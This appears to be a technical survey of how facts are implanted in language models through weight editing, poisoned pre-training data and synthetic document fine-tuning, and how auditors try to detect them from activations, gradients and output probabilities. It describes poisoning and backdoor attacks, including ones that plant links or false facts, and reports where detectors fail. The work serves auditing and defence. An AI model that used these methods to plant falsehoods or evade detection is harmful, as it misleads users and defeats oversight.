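# Detecting implanted facts in language models from traces in their activations

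## How facts are put into a language model and what an auditor can inspect

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on a large body of writing also teaches it facts about the world, so it continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Most of what it learns is genuine knowledge, meaning that it came from ordinary training data and nobody set out to insert it. An implanted fact is a claim that someone deliberately put into the model. It may be true, as when a developer corrects an outdated answer, or false, as when an attacker spreads a lie.

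Someone who did not implant the fact may want to check the model. This auditor might work for the developer, a regulator, or a company that downloaded the model from a public repository. An implant has to change something inside the model, since otherwise the model would answer as before. Any measurable difference caused by the implant is a trace. How much of the trace an auditor can read depends on how the fact was implanted and what the auditor can access.

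### Inside the model

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

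where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term $a$ brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer the model reads its prediction off the final token's vector. The vectors $h$ are the model's activations, also called hidden states.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes $a$ and $m$. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. A changed weight may change the activations a lot on one text and hardly at all on another, so an auditor who reads activations also has to choose which texts to run through the model.

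Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). A model knows the fact, in a limited sense, if it produces the object when prompted with the subject and relation. To find where this lookup happens, Meng and colleagues ran factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They scrambled the subject's name with noise, then restored single activations from the clean run to see which ones recovered the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position depended on the middle-layer MLPs, which led to the view that an MLP works like a lookup table, taking in a subject and returning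 its stored properties.

### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights directly so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. It normally happens after the model has finished training, and it doesn't involve training the model on documents about the new fact.

Locate-and-edit methods take the lookup table literally. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which comes from the same paper, picks one MLP matrix $W$ in a middle layer. It computes a key vector $k_*$, the activation that the subject's name produces at that point, averaged over a few random contexts. It then searches for a value vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer with the new object, say "Paris" for the Space Needle, which stands in Seattle. Finally it rewrites the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

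$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

$\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and what the matrix returned before the edit. The method estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text to describe the keys the matrix normally receives, and uses it to keep the update from disturbing them. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one, and inserting a single fact requires only this simple change to one layer.

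ROME does not scale to many facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves for a whole batch of key-value pairs at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). After 10,000 edits, all using true facts, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied one fact at a time.

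The other family uses a second network to edit the model. Ordinary training on a single new answer tends to overfit, so the model may miss a rephrased question or change its answers to unrelated ones. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) trains a small editor network, MEND, to convert the raw gradient, the direction in which an ordinary training step would push the weights, into a better weight change. The editor is trained on sample edits, with one penalty when a paraphrase of the question fails to get the new answer and another when the answer to an unrelated question changes. This is practical because the gradient for one token is a column times a row. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, the editor can work with 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

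MEND handles many edits at once by adding up their weight changes, which can partly cancel each other out. To address this, Tan, Zhang and Fu proposed MALMEN in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (2023). MALMEN solves a least-squares problem to find the single weight change that best reproduces the effect of all the individual changes, and it scales to thousands of facts. *PropMEND* (2025) keeps MEND's sequence of computing the gradient, modifying it and applying it, but changes the objectives that train the editor.

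### Poisoned training data

A language model is trained in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of mostly unvetted web text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Many developers also add continual pre-training, which updates the model on newer text. Anyone who can insert material into any of these datasets can poison the model without editing its weights directly.

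Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, where the model misbehaves only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, but an implanted fact needs no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried both on models of up to 7 billion weights. To implant facts, they planted dialogues that always gave the wrong answer to a comparison, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. When they controlled 0.1% of the pre-training data, the effect was still measurable after post-training, and it affected any user who asked about the topic.

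Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. That number probably doesn't carry over to facts, because a false fact competes with every true statement of the matter, while a trigger phrase is new to the model and nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured the effect of this competition during continual pre-training, on a corpus made up only of true and false versions of 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. At 50% the figure was 27 to 33%, and at 90% or more it passed 55%.

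In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that some of the text outsiders plant on public web pages survives crawling and quality filters and ends up in training sets. They also found that post-training weakens the effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%. This result is less alarming than that of Zhang and colleagues, though both experiments used models much smaller than current commercial ones.

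### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning also works through text, but the person making the implant runs the training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. One of their claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). A language model then lists kinds of documents that could come from such a world, generates ideas for specific documents of each kind, writes them, and critiques and revises its drafts. The resulting textbooks, articles and papers all treat the claim as true.

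Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, to predict the text, as in pre-training. They also put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a smaller set of 10,000 documents per fact and a single pass through them. The implanted facts in *Believe It or Not* range from the plausible (Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law), and implanting works much better for the plausible ones.

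Training on synthetic documents can come before other stages of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) do it between pre-training and the later training in good behaviour. Their documents discuss the model's specification, which is the developer's account of how the model should act, and are meant to help the later training generalise better.

### Probes and how to score them

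The simplest instrument for reading activations is a linear probe, a small classifier. The auditor collects activations $h$ from texts with known labels, for example true and false statements, and fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for one label and near 0 for the other ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1). The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations. There is an even cruder way to get one, which is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. According to the LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts*, earlier work found that for truth this generalises at least as well as the fitted version.

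A probe's score on its own training examples is very weak evidence that it works. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false quiz answers, using activations with 8,192 components each. With so many more components than examples, a probe can separate almost any labelling perfectly, even a random one. It should therefore be tested on items left out of training, preferably from topics that were also left out, since it can otherwise learn to distinguish topics, such as baking and physics. In a stricter test, the same researchers used statements from 60 topics, trained on 59 and tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic.

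A detector tested on 100 implanted and 100 untouched facts might flag 90 facts, 72 of them implanted and 18 untouched.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 72/90, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of implants that the detector catches: 72/100, or 72%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2 \times 0.80 \times 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72)$, or about 76%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of untouched facts that the detector flags: 18/100, or 18%.

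Chance level is what a detector scores with no information. Flagging facts by coin toss gives about 50% on all four measures here. But flagging every fact gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which makes an F1 of 67%. An F1 in the sixties is therefore less impressive than it looks. Precision also depends on the share of facts that are implanted. Implants will be rare in a real model, so the same detector's precision will be far lower than 80%.

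### Implanted, false, recent, malicious

A fact can be implanted without being false, recent or malicious, though these four properties are easy to confuse. A fact is recent for a given model if the model learned it late in training, however old the event. Whether an implant is malicious depends on the intent of the person who made it.

A museum might put pages on the web that give its correct founding date, hoping that language models will learn it. If those pages appear at random points in pre-training, the date is an implant but has none of the other three properties.

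Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, a case study in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), provide an example of a falsehood that nobody implanted in a model. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. A model that encountered those posts early in training, in an ordinary web crawl, would have learned the false claim even though the posters weren't targeting language models, whatever they wanted their readers to think.

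Recent and nothing else: Tan and colleagues point out that a model trained before 2023 would probably still place the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain. Refresh it on a year of ordinary news and it learns, correctly and late, that he plays for Inter Miami. (If a developer makes that correction with MEND instead, the fact is recent and implanted, but still true and well meant.)

Malice can't occur alone in this way, because it describes the purpose of an implant. But an implant can be malicious without having either of the other two properties. For example, somebody might scatter a private person's real home address through a pre-training set so that the model will give it to anyone who asks.

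An instrument usually measures a different property from the one the auditor wants to know about, and no probe can detect intentions. A probe for truth might catch the bushfire story but would miss both the museum and the home address. A probe for lateness would flag the Messi fact. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts alongside 20 false ones so that a probe could not score well merely by recognising synthetic material.

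### What the auditor asks, and what the auditor has

An auditor whose copy of Llama recommends baking cakes at 450°F could be asking whether anyone has changed the model since Meta released it, what the change was about, or whether this particular claim was implanted.

Knowing that a model has been fine-tuned tells an auditor little, since people fine-tune open models all the time for harmless reasons. Knowing the topic of the fine-tuning is not enough either, because a recipe company and a saboteur could both train a model on baking. Testing whether a specific claim was implanted is more direct, but someone must already suspect that claim, and an auditor who clears a thousand claims still can't be certain about the next one. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether specific facts were changed by knowledge editing, with some success on edits of a known type, and leaves detecting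 whether a model has been edited at all to future work.

What an auditor can do about any of these depends on access. An auditor with the training data can search it for the planted documents, and one with a reference model, the version from before the suspected change, can compare the two models. An auditor with the weights can run the model on any text, collect its activations, and create examples for training a detector. *Has this Fact been Edited?* trained its detector on edits the researchers had made in a base model, then applied it to edits in a fine-tuned relative. An outside auditor might get activations through an interface without the weights, or only outputs, which can be next-token probabilities or just text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences against poisoning similarly, by whether the defender can filter the training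 set, steer the training, or only examine the finished model using a small clean dataset.

The route of the implant decides which of these are any use.

| Route | When it acts | Documents to search? | Clean earlier version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | After training, on finished weights | None | Yes, the model before the edit |
| Poisoned data | Pre-training, a later refresh, or post-training | Yes, a tiny share of a vast set | Not if the poison runs all through pre-training |
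| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Usually on a finished chat model, sometimes before post-training | Yes, thousands of them | Yes, the model before fine-tuning |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can ask it about a suspicious fact, but the answer poorly predicts how the model will use that fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching copies on the true versions. Each model then played a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct questions, but the rule picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the copies trained on true statements. Direct questions can also miss a false fact that does affect the game.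 With 500 statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital on 15 of 33 direct tests, yet those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick switched from the true capital to the false one.

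## Spectral signatures of poisoned training data

Much of the early work on finding planted training data through a network's activations concerned image classifiers. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered an attacker who takes a few hundred pictures of planes, puts a small mark on each (in one case a single grey pixel), labels them "bird" and adds them to someone else's training set. The trained network still recognises ordinary planes but classifies planes with the mark as birds.

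The training pictures labelled "bird" now consist of thousands of real birds and a few hundred marked planes, and the two groups produce different activations. A spectral signature is a direction of unusually high variance in the activations of a training set, caused by a poisoned minority like this one. (The spectrum is the list of variances along the data's main directions, from largest to smallest.)

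### The algorithm

The developer, who has the training set and suspects poison somewhere in it, proceeds as follows.

1. Train the network on everything, poison included.
2. Take one class and record the activation vector $h_i$ of each example at one of the later layers.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting the class average: $\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \bar{h}$.
4. Stack the centred vectors into a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the class varies most.
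5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, $\tau_i = (\tilde{h}_i \cdot v)^2$.
6. Delete the examples with the highest scores. After doing this for every class, retrain from scratch on the rest.

The developer also has to guess how many poisoned examples there could be, and Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times that number from each class. If the developer correctly guesses 250 and there are ten classes of 5,000 clean pictures each, this removes at least 3,500 clean pictures, or 7% of them, which still leaves enough to train an image classifier.

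The same calculation on the raw pixels did not find the poison, because one grey pixel hardly changes a picture. But a network trained to label this plane a bird can't rely on the engines, the tail fin or the runway, which all indicate "plane", so it learns to respond very strongly to the pixel. By the later layers, the pixel causes a large shift in the activations. Even there, cruder measurements, such as the length of each vector or its projection onto a random direction, did not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones well enough.

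### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the method works. Suppose the clean activations in a class have mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned ones have mean $\mu_W$. Poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, less than half, and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

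then there is a cut-off, measured along $v$ from the class average, that fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples fall short of.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class. Writing $\Delta$ for $\mu_D - \mu_W$, it is

$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^T$$

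The terms with $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ give the variance within each group, which is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The term with $\Delta$ adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ along the line that joins the two means, and none at right angles to it. Under the lemma's condition, this added variance is large enough that the direction of greatest variance lies within about 35 degrees of the line. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the fraction of each group that can lie far from its own mean along that direction.

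With $\sigma = 1$ and 5% of the class poisoned, the lemma requires a squared distance between the means of at least 6/0.05 = 120, or a distance of about 11. If 0.25% is poisoned, the squared distance must be at least 2,400 and the distance about 49. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would be 0.00025% of a training set of 100 million, and the required distance would be about 1,550. A rare implant therefore has to shift the activations far more than a common one for the lemma's guarantee to hold.

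The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for very heavy tails, and real activations may well have lighter ones, so the method can succeed at smaller distances. But the cautious proof accounts for only part of the difficulty with rare poison. Suppose the clean bird images have a variance of 1 in one natural direction, say from close-ups to specks in the sky, and hardly vary in the direction of the poison. The poison's direction then has the largest variance only if $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$ exceeds 1, which takes a distance of about 4.6 at 5% poison and about 20 at 0.25%. At smaller distances, $v$ picks out the specks instead of the poison.

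Detecting rarer poison also requires a larger sample. For a finite training set, Tran and colleagues raise the constant from 6 to 10 and require a number of examples that grows as $d/\varepsilon$ times a logarithm, where $d$ is the number of components in each activation vector and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data. The Llama activations in Slocum and colleagues' experiments have 8,192 components, so with a poisoned share of 0.25%, $d/\varepsilon$ alone is about 3.3 million.

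### Results on pictures

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small pictures, with 5,000 training examples in each of ten classes. Tran and colleagues added 250 marked pictures to one class. The trained network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.8% of marked test pictures, depending on the mark and the classes involved. One round of removal eliminated all 250 poisoned pictures in four of the eight main trials. After retraining, the rate at which the network misclassified marked pictures was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data, and its accuracy on unmarked pictures stayed between 92% and 93%.

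The two worst trials left 57 and 24 poisoned pictures behind. Both used a single-pixel mark, and in both the network had learned the backdoor less well than in the other trials. This fits the explanation from amplification, since a network that responds only weakly to the mark has less of a signature to find. (The few survivors were too few to reinstall the backdoor.)

The singular values, which measure how much a class varies along each of its main directions, show the effect directly.

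| Class | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and marked planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats only | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and marked cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both cases, the poison seems to add a new top direction and move the old ones down a place. The second and third largest values with poison are close to the largest and second largest without it. The new direction's value is a third larger than the next for the birds, and more than four fifths larger for the cats.

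The signature should be harder to see in a more varied class, because the natural directions then have more variance. To test this, the same researchers merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" and planted marked cars among the pets, and also marked pets among the cars. At most six poisoned pictures survived the removal in any trial. This is reassuring for pictures, but even a class of cats and dogs is much more uniform than the text used to train a language model.

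### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the same observation but looked for groups instead of a direction. They reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions and split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres. K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so they also check the cluster sizes, and a small cluster suggests poisoning. Clean classes tended to split into halves of about equal size. In a poisoned class, more than 99% of the poisoned examples were separated from the clean data, in a cluster about as large as the poisoned share.

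A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and have it classify the removed examples. If it classifies most of the cluster's "speed limit" signs as stop signs, somebody probably changed the labels. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a text classifier for film reviews. They added a fixed signature to some positive reviews and labelled them negative, and these reviews again formed their own cluster.

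Both methods need the poison to be a minority of its class. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested them on CIFAR-10 with a small network and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set. All the poison went into one class, so it made up about 9%, 33% or 50% of that class. As the poisoning rate rose, the spectral score's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.81 and then to 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one, and random scoring gives 0.5. Clustering caught 92% and 96% of the poison at the two lower rates but none at the highest, although the backdoor worked on 97% of marked pictures.

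The spectral result follows from where the average of the mixed class lies, which is between the clean and poisoned means and nearer to that of the larger group. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the poisoned mean is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as far from the average as the clean mean is. That ratio is about 10 when poison makes up 9% of the class, 2 at a third and 1 at a half. At a half, the squared score cannot separate the groups, however far apart their means are. Clustering probably failed for a related reason, since Tamang's version flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the class.

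### Whether poison has to separate

These methods assume that poisoned and clean examples occupy different regions of activation space. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash reported in 2019 that hidden-trigger poisoning, in which the planted pictures don't visibly contain the trigger, largely escaped the spectral method. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that many known attacks produce this separation, but showed that an attacker can suppress it while keeping the backdoor working. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that separation can also be poor when the attacker makes no effort to suppress it, as with single-pixel marks on CIFAR-10.

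Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023, with Mądry, who helped introduce spectral signatures) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every defence needs some assumption of this kind. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the trained network became more likely to answer "cat" when someone added a hat to another picture. The labels were all correct, and cats in hats are rare but plausible. Adding a tennis ball has a similar effect without any tampering with the training data, because the network has learned from ordinary photographs that a ball means the class "tennis ball". Without knowing what natural data look like, nobody can tell which features an attacker planted. This claim is less precise than the formal proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, but it applies very widely. Much the same problem arises when a museum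 spreads its own correct founding date, since the planted information is true.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it improves the network's performance on such examples. A good trigger scores high because the network learns it from a few examples. But a false fact that competes with true statements, as in Churina and colleagues' experiment, probably doesn't score high.

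### Tests on code models

Researchers have since applied the method to models that write or describe code. These models output text, so there are no ready-made classes, and researchers now usually score examples on the top ten singular vectors instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested how well these settings work. They used CodeBERT and CodeT5 to summarise Python functions in English, and poisoned training data taught both models to give a fixed, reassuring summary of any function containing a trigger. They compared 28 settings on nine attacks, which combined three kinds of trigger with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

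Other settings worked better than the usual ones in six of the nine cases. In the most extreme case, the backdoor still worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time after cleaning with the best ones. At 1% poison, the backdoor worked 11% of the time on average after cleaning with ten or more singular vectors, and 98% of the time with three or fewer. This is consistent with the covariance calculation, because the direction of a rare poison is unlikely to have the greatest variance and may rank lower among the singular vectors.

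An auditor cannot simply adopt the best settings, because Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model after each attempt and testing the trigger, which a real defender doesn't know. They also ran a small test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion weights, and chose the settings assuming the defender knew the poison rate was 1%. Using fifty vectors instead of ten halved the success rates of two kinds of trigger, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%, but the third kind still worked every time.

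Those attacks all had triggers. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studies an attack without one, which is much closer to an implanted fact. Each training example pairs a task description with code that carries it out. The poisoned examples keep the description but replace the code with an insecure version that does the same job. Improta trained three models, each with at most a few hundred million weights, on training sets in which 5 to 20% of the examples were poisoned.

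Spectral signatures reached their best F1, 0.34, on the CodeT5+ model with 20% of the training data poisoned. Flagging every example would have scored 0.33. The method did pick up some signal, since half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with a fifth of the whole set, but it missed three quarters of the poisoned examples. On CodeBERT at the same poisoning rate, only 3% of the flagged examples were poisoned, which is worse than picking examples at random. Activation clustering reached a best F1 of 0.40, and one version of it flagged about 60% of the examples in a clean training set.

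An ordinary security scanner, which checks the code for known unsafe patterns without examining a model, did better than either, with an F1 of 0.70 at 20% poison and 0.40 at 5%. The models were small and the training set had only about 1,200 examples, so the exact figures may not carry over to a large language model. Still, a tool that inspects content has an advantage when the content is the only thing wrong with an example.

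### What carries over to facts

An implanted fact is more like Improta's insecure code than like a plane image marked with a grey pixel. Amplification depends on a cue that helps the model predict its output. A classifier, for example, learns to respond strongly to the grey pixel because the pixel predicts the label. Suppose instead that some training documents give 350°F as the temperature for baking a cake and others give 450°F, but the documents are otherwise indistinguishable. No earlier word predicts which number comes next, so the model gains nothing by representing the two kinds of document differently before the number.

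If the planted documents share a cue, such as a style or a source, the model can learn to use it and a signature may appear. The tag that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each synthetic document would presumably be such a cue. But the signature would then separate tagged documents from untagged ones, regardless of whether their claims were true.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a related problem in retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer a question. It screened the documents for false passages by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The screen did worse than chance because another language model had written the false passages, and they read naturally. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, is designed to be unusual. The screen tested text rather than activations, but its failure rules out unnatural wording, the easiest cue a model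 might have picked up.

A pre-training corpus also has no classes to run the calculation on. Across the whole corpus, the planted documents may be so rare that their direction explains too little of the variance to rank near the top. An auditor could sort the corpus by topic and run the calculation on cake recipes alone, where the planted share may be much larger. The auditor would need to suspect cake recipes already, or else check every topic and accept some false alarms in each. The planted share can also be too large. Slocum and colleagues trained on equal numbers of synthetic documents and web pages, and at one half the spectral score is useless even if the two groups separate perfectly. Clustering would return two equal halves, much as it does for a clean class.

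The activations of a large language model carry a usable signal of poisoning in fine-tuning data with triggers. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of several question-answering sets so that Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, would add a malicious link to its answer whenever the trigger appeared. CUBE, an existing filter that clusters hidden states, caught at least 98% of the poison in all 16 tests, but its F1 ranged from 31 to 71% because it also flagged clean examples. On one set, about three in four of the examples it flagged were clean.

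Zhao and colleagues get better results by using gradients instead of activations. For each training example, they compute the gradient at the model's output layer and measure how evenly it spreads over its singular directions. The gradient spreads more evenly for poisoned examples, probably because the model has to answer the question and also learn to attach the link. The method caught every poisoned example in all 16 tests, with an F1 between 70% and nearly 100%. It is doubtful that this would work for a plain false statement, since a document about baking cakes at 450°F doesn't require the model to do two things at once.

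All these filters need the training data. A developer has it and can run the filters before releasing a model. An auditor who downloads the finished model usually doesn't have it, and can't substitute other texts, because the signature comes from the poisoned examples themselves. An auditor who already suspects the cake recipe could write new documents about it, but the filters would then analyze those documents, not the training data.

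An auditor without the training data can still study how the finished model responds to chosen prompts. *Watch the Weights* (2025) illustrates some of the difficulties of using activations this way, on a model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. Another option that needs no training data is to examine the singular vectors of the difference between two versions' weights. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea tested poisoning without a trigger, where 10 to 50 examples among about 1,000 teach a model to include a particular name or sentence in its answers on one kind of task. Their auditor has the model from before fine-tuning but no training data, and tries to find the affected task in a list of 141. Differences in hidden states between the two models located the task no better than differences in their next-token probabilities, which an auditor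 can get without access to either model's internals.

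## Traces left by knowledge editing

With no planted documents to search for, an auditor who suspects knowledge editing has to examine the model itself. The easiest check is to run standard tests, but a single edit barely changes the scores. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang et al., 2024) used ROME to put single pieces of misinformation into Llama 3 8B, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips. Averaged over five edits, the model's score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Edits that corrected one of the model's own errors lowered the BoolQ score slightly more, to 59.9%, so the scores didn't show whether an edit was harmful.

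This isn't surprising, since almost none of the test questions relate to the edited fact. More targeted questions detect more changes. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checked answers that an edit should not have changed, and found that only 42% stayed the same after ROME edits to Llama 3 8B. But an auditor without the original model can't tell which answers have changed.

Large numbers of edits can do more obvious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits one after another. Three of the five pairings of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although the edits still worked. A cautiously tuned form of fine-tuning avoided this, leaving Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places. The edits still changed how much the model relies on its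 memory when a document contradicts it. On unedited facts, this balance between memory and document varied 36% less from fact to fact than before.

### Detecting edits from activations and probabilities

*Has this Fact been Edited?* studies edits to two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using four methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN). The new facts came from two standard datasets, zsRE (questions and answers) and CounterFact (deliberately false statements). The researchers attempted 1,000 edits for each of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset. ROME and MEND made each edit separately to the original model, while MEMIT and MALMEN made all 1,000 at once.

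Many edits failed. The researchers kept an edit only if the new answer was also the model's top choice for a reworded prompt, because an auditor wouldn't know the original wording. This left 127 to 878 edits per combination.

For each fact, they ran the reworded prompt and recorded two sets of numbers. One was the last layer's activations at the last token, where information about the subject and the relation has come together. The other was the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained AdaBoost, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees, on only 126 examples, half of them edited facts and half untouched. (The combination with the fewest successful edits had just 127, and they needed some of those for testing.)

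As a check, they also trained the classifier on the same facts in the unedited models. Its F1 stayed between 46 and 51%, so the classifier wasn't just recognising the kind of fact they had chosen to edit. The table gives the F1 scores for the edited versions of GPT-J, on zsRE and then CounterFact.

| Editing method | Activations and probabilities | Activations only | Probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
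| ROME | 98.0 / 90.7 | 96.8 / 86.0 | 96.4 / 89.2 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 / 77.9 | 80.2 / 65.3 | 86.7 / 75.6 |
| MEND | 81.4 / 59.4 | 60.4 / 59.4 | 81.9 / 76.5 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 / 62.0 | 49.7 / 57.1 | 74.0 / 65.2 |

ROME edits are easy to detect and MEMIT edits are fairly easy. Edits made by MEND and MALMEN, which use a trained editor network, are much harder to detect. Most of the F1 scores for MALMEN are below the 67% that flagging every fact would give, and the 49.7% from activations alone is no better than random guessing. For MEMIT on GPT-J, increasing the number of training examples from 50 to 300 raised the F1 score from probabilities only from 85.4% to 87.2%. A larger training set made no difference for MEND and MALMEN.

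The classifier did better with probabilities alone than with activations alone in 12 of the 16 combinations. In six, it did better with probabilities alone than with both together. Anything the probabilities reveal must already be in the last layer's activations, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from them. The classifier fails to find it there, probably because 126 examples are too few to pick out the useful combination from thousands of components. The choice of layer also matters, since edited and untouched facts begin to separate only after the edited layers, and the second-to-last layer sometimes works better than the last.

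### What the detector reads

The researchers' explanation is that editing makes a model unusually confident. In the unedited GPT-J, the probability of the most likely next token was usually low, and it was similar for the facts chosen for editing and the others. Editing raised this probability for the edited facts, most with ROME and MEND and least with MALMEN.

MEND also raised the probabilities for facts it had not edited. On CounterFact, the detector that used only probabilities caught 96% of MEND's edits in GPT-J, but its precision was 64%. With equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, it therefore flagged more than half of the unedited ones.

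If this account is right, the detector measures the model's confidence in a fact and uses it to infer where the fact came from. But models also have high confidence in facts that appeared thousands of times in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. GPT-J had low confidence in most of the unedited facts in these tests, so the results don't show how often the detector would wrongly flag a well-known fact. The detector could also miss edits that leave the model only moderately confident, as seems to happen with many of MALMEN's edits.

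The signal carries over between closely related models. A detector trained on edits in GPT2-XL reached an F1 of 95% on ROME edits in an instruction-tuned version of the model, compared with 96.6% in GPT2-XL. Detection of MEMIT and MALMEN edits also transferred with little loss.

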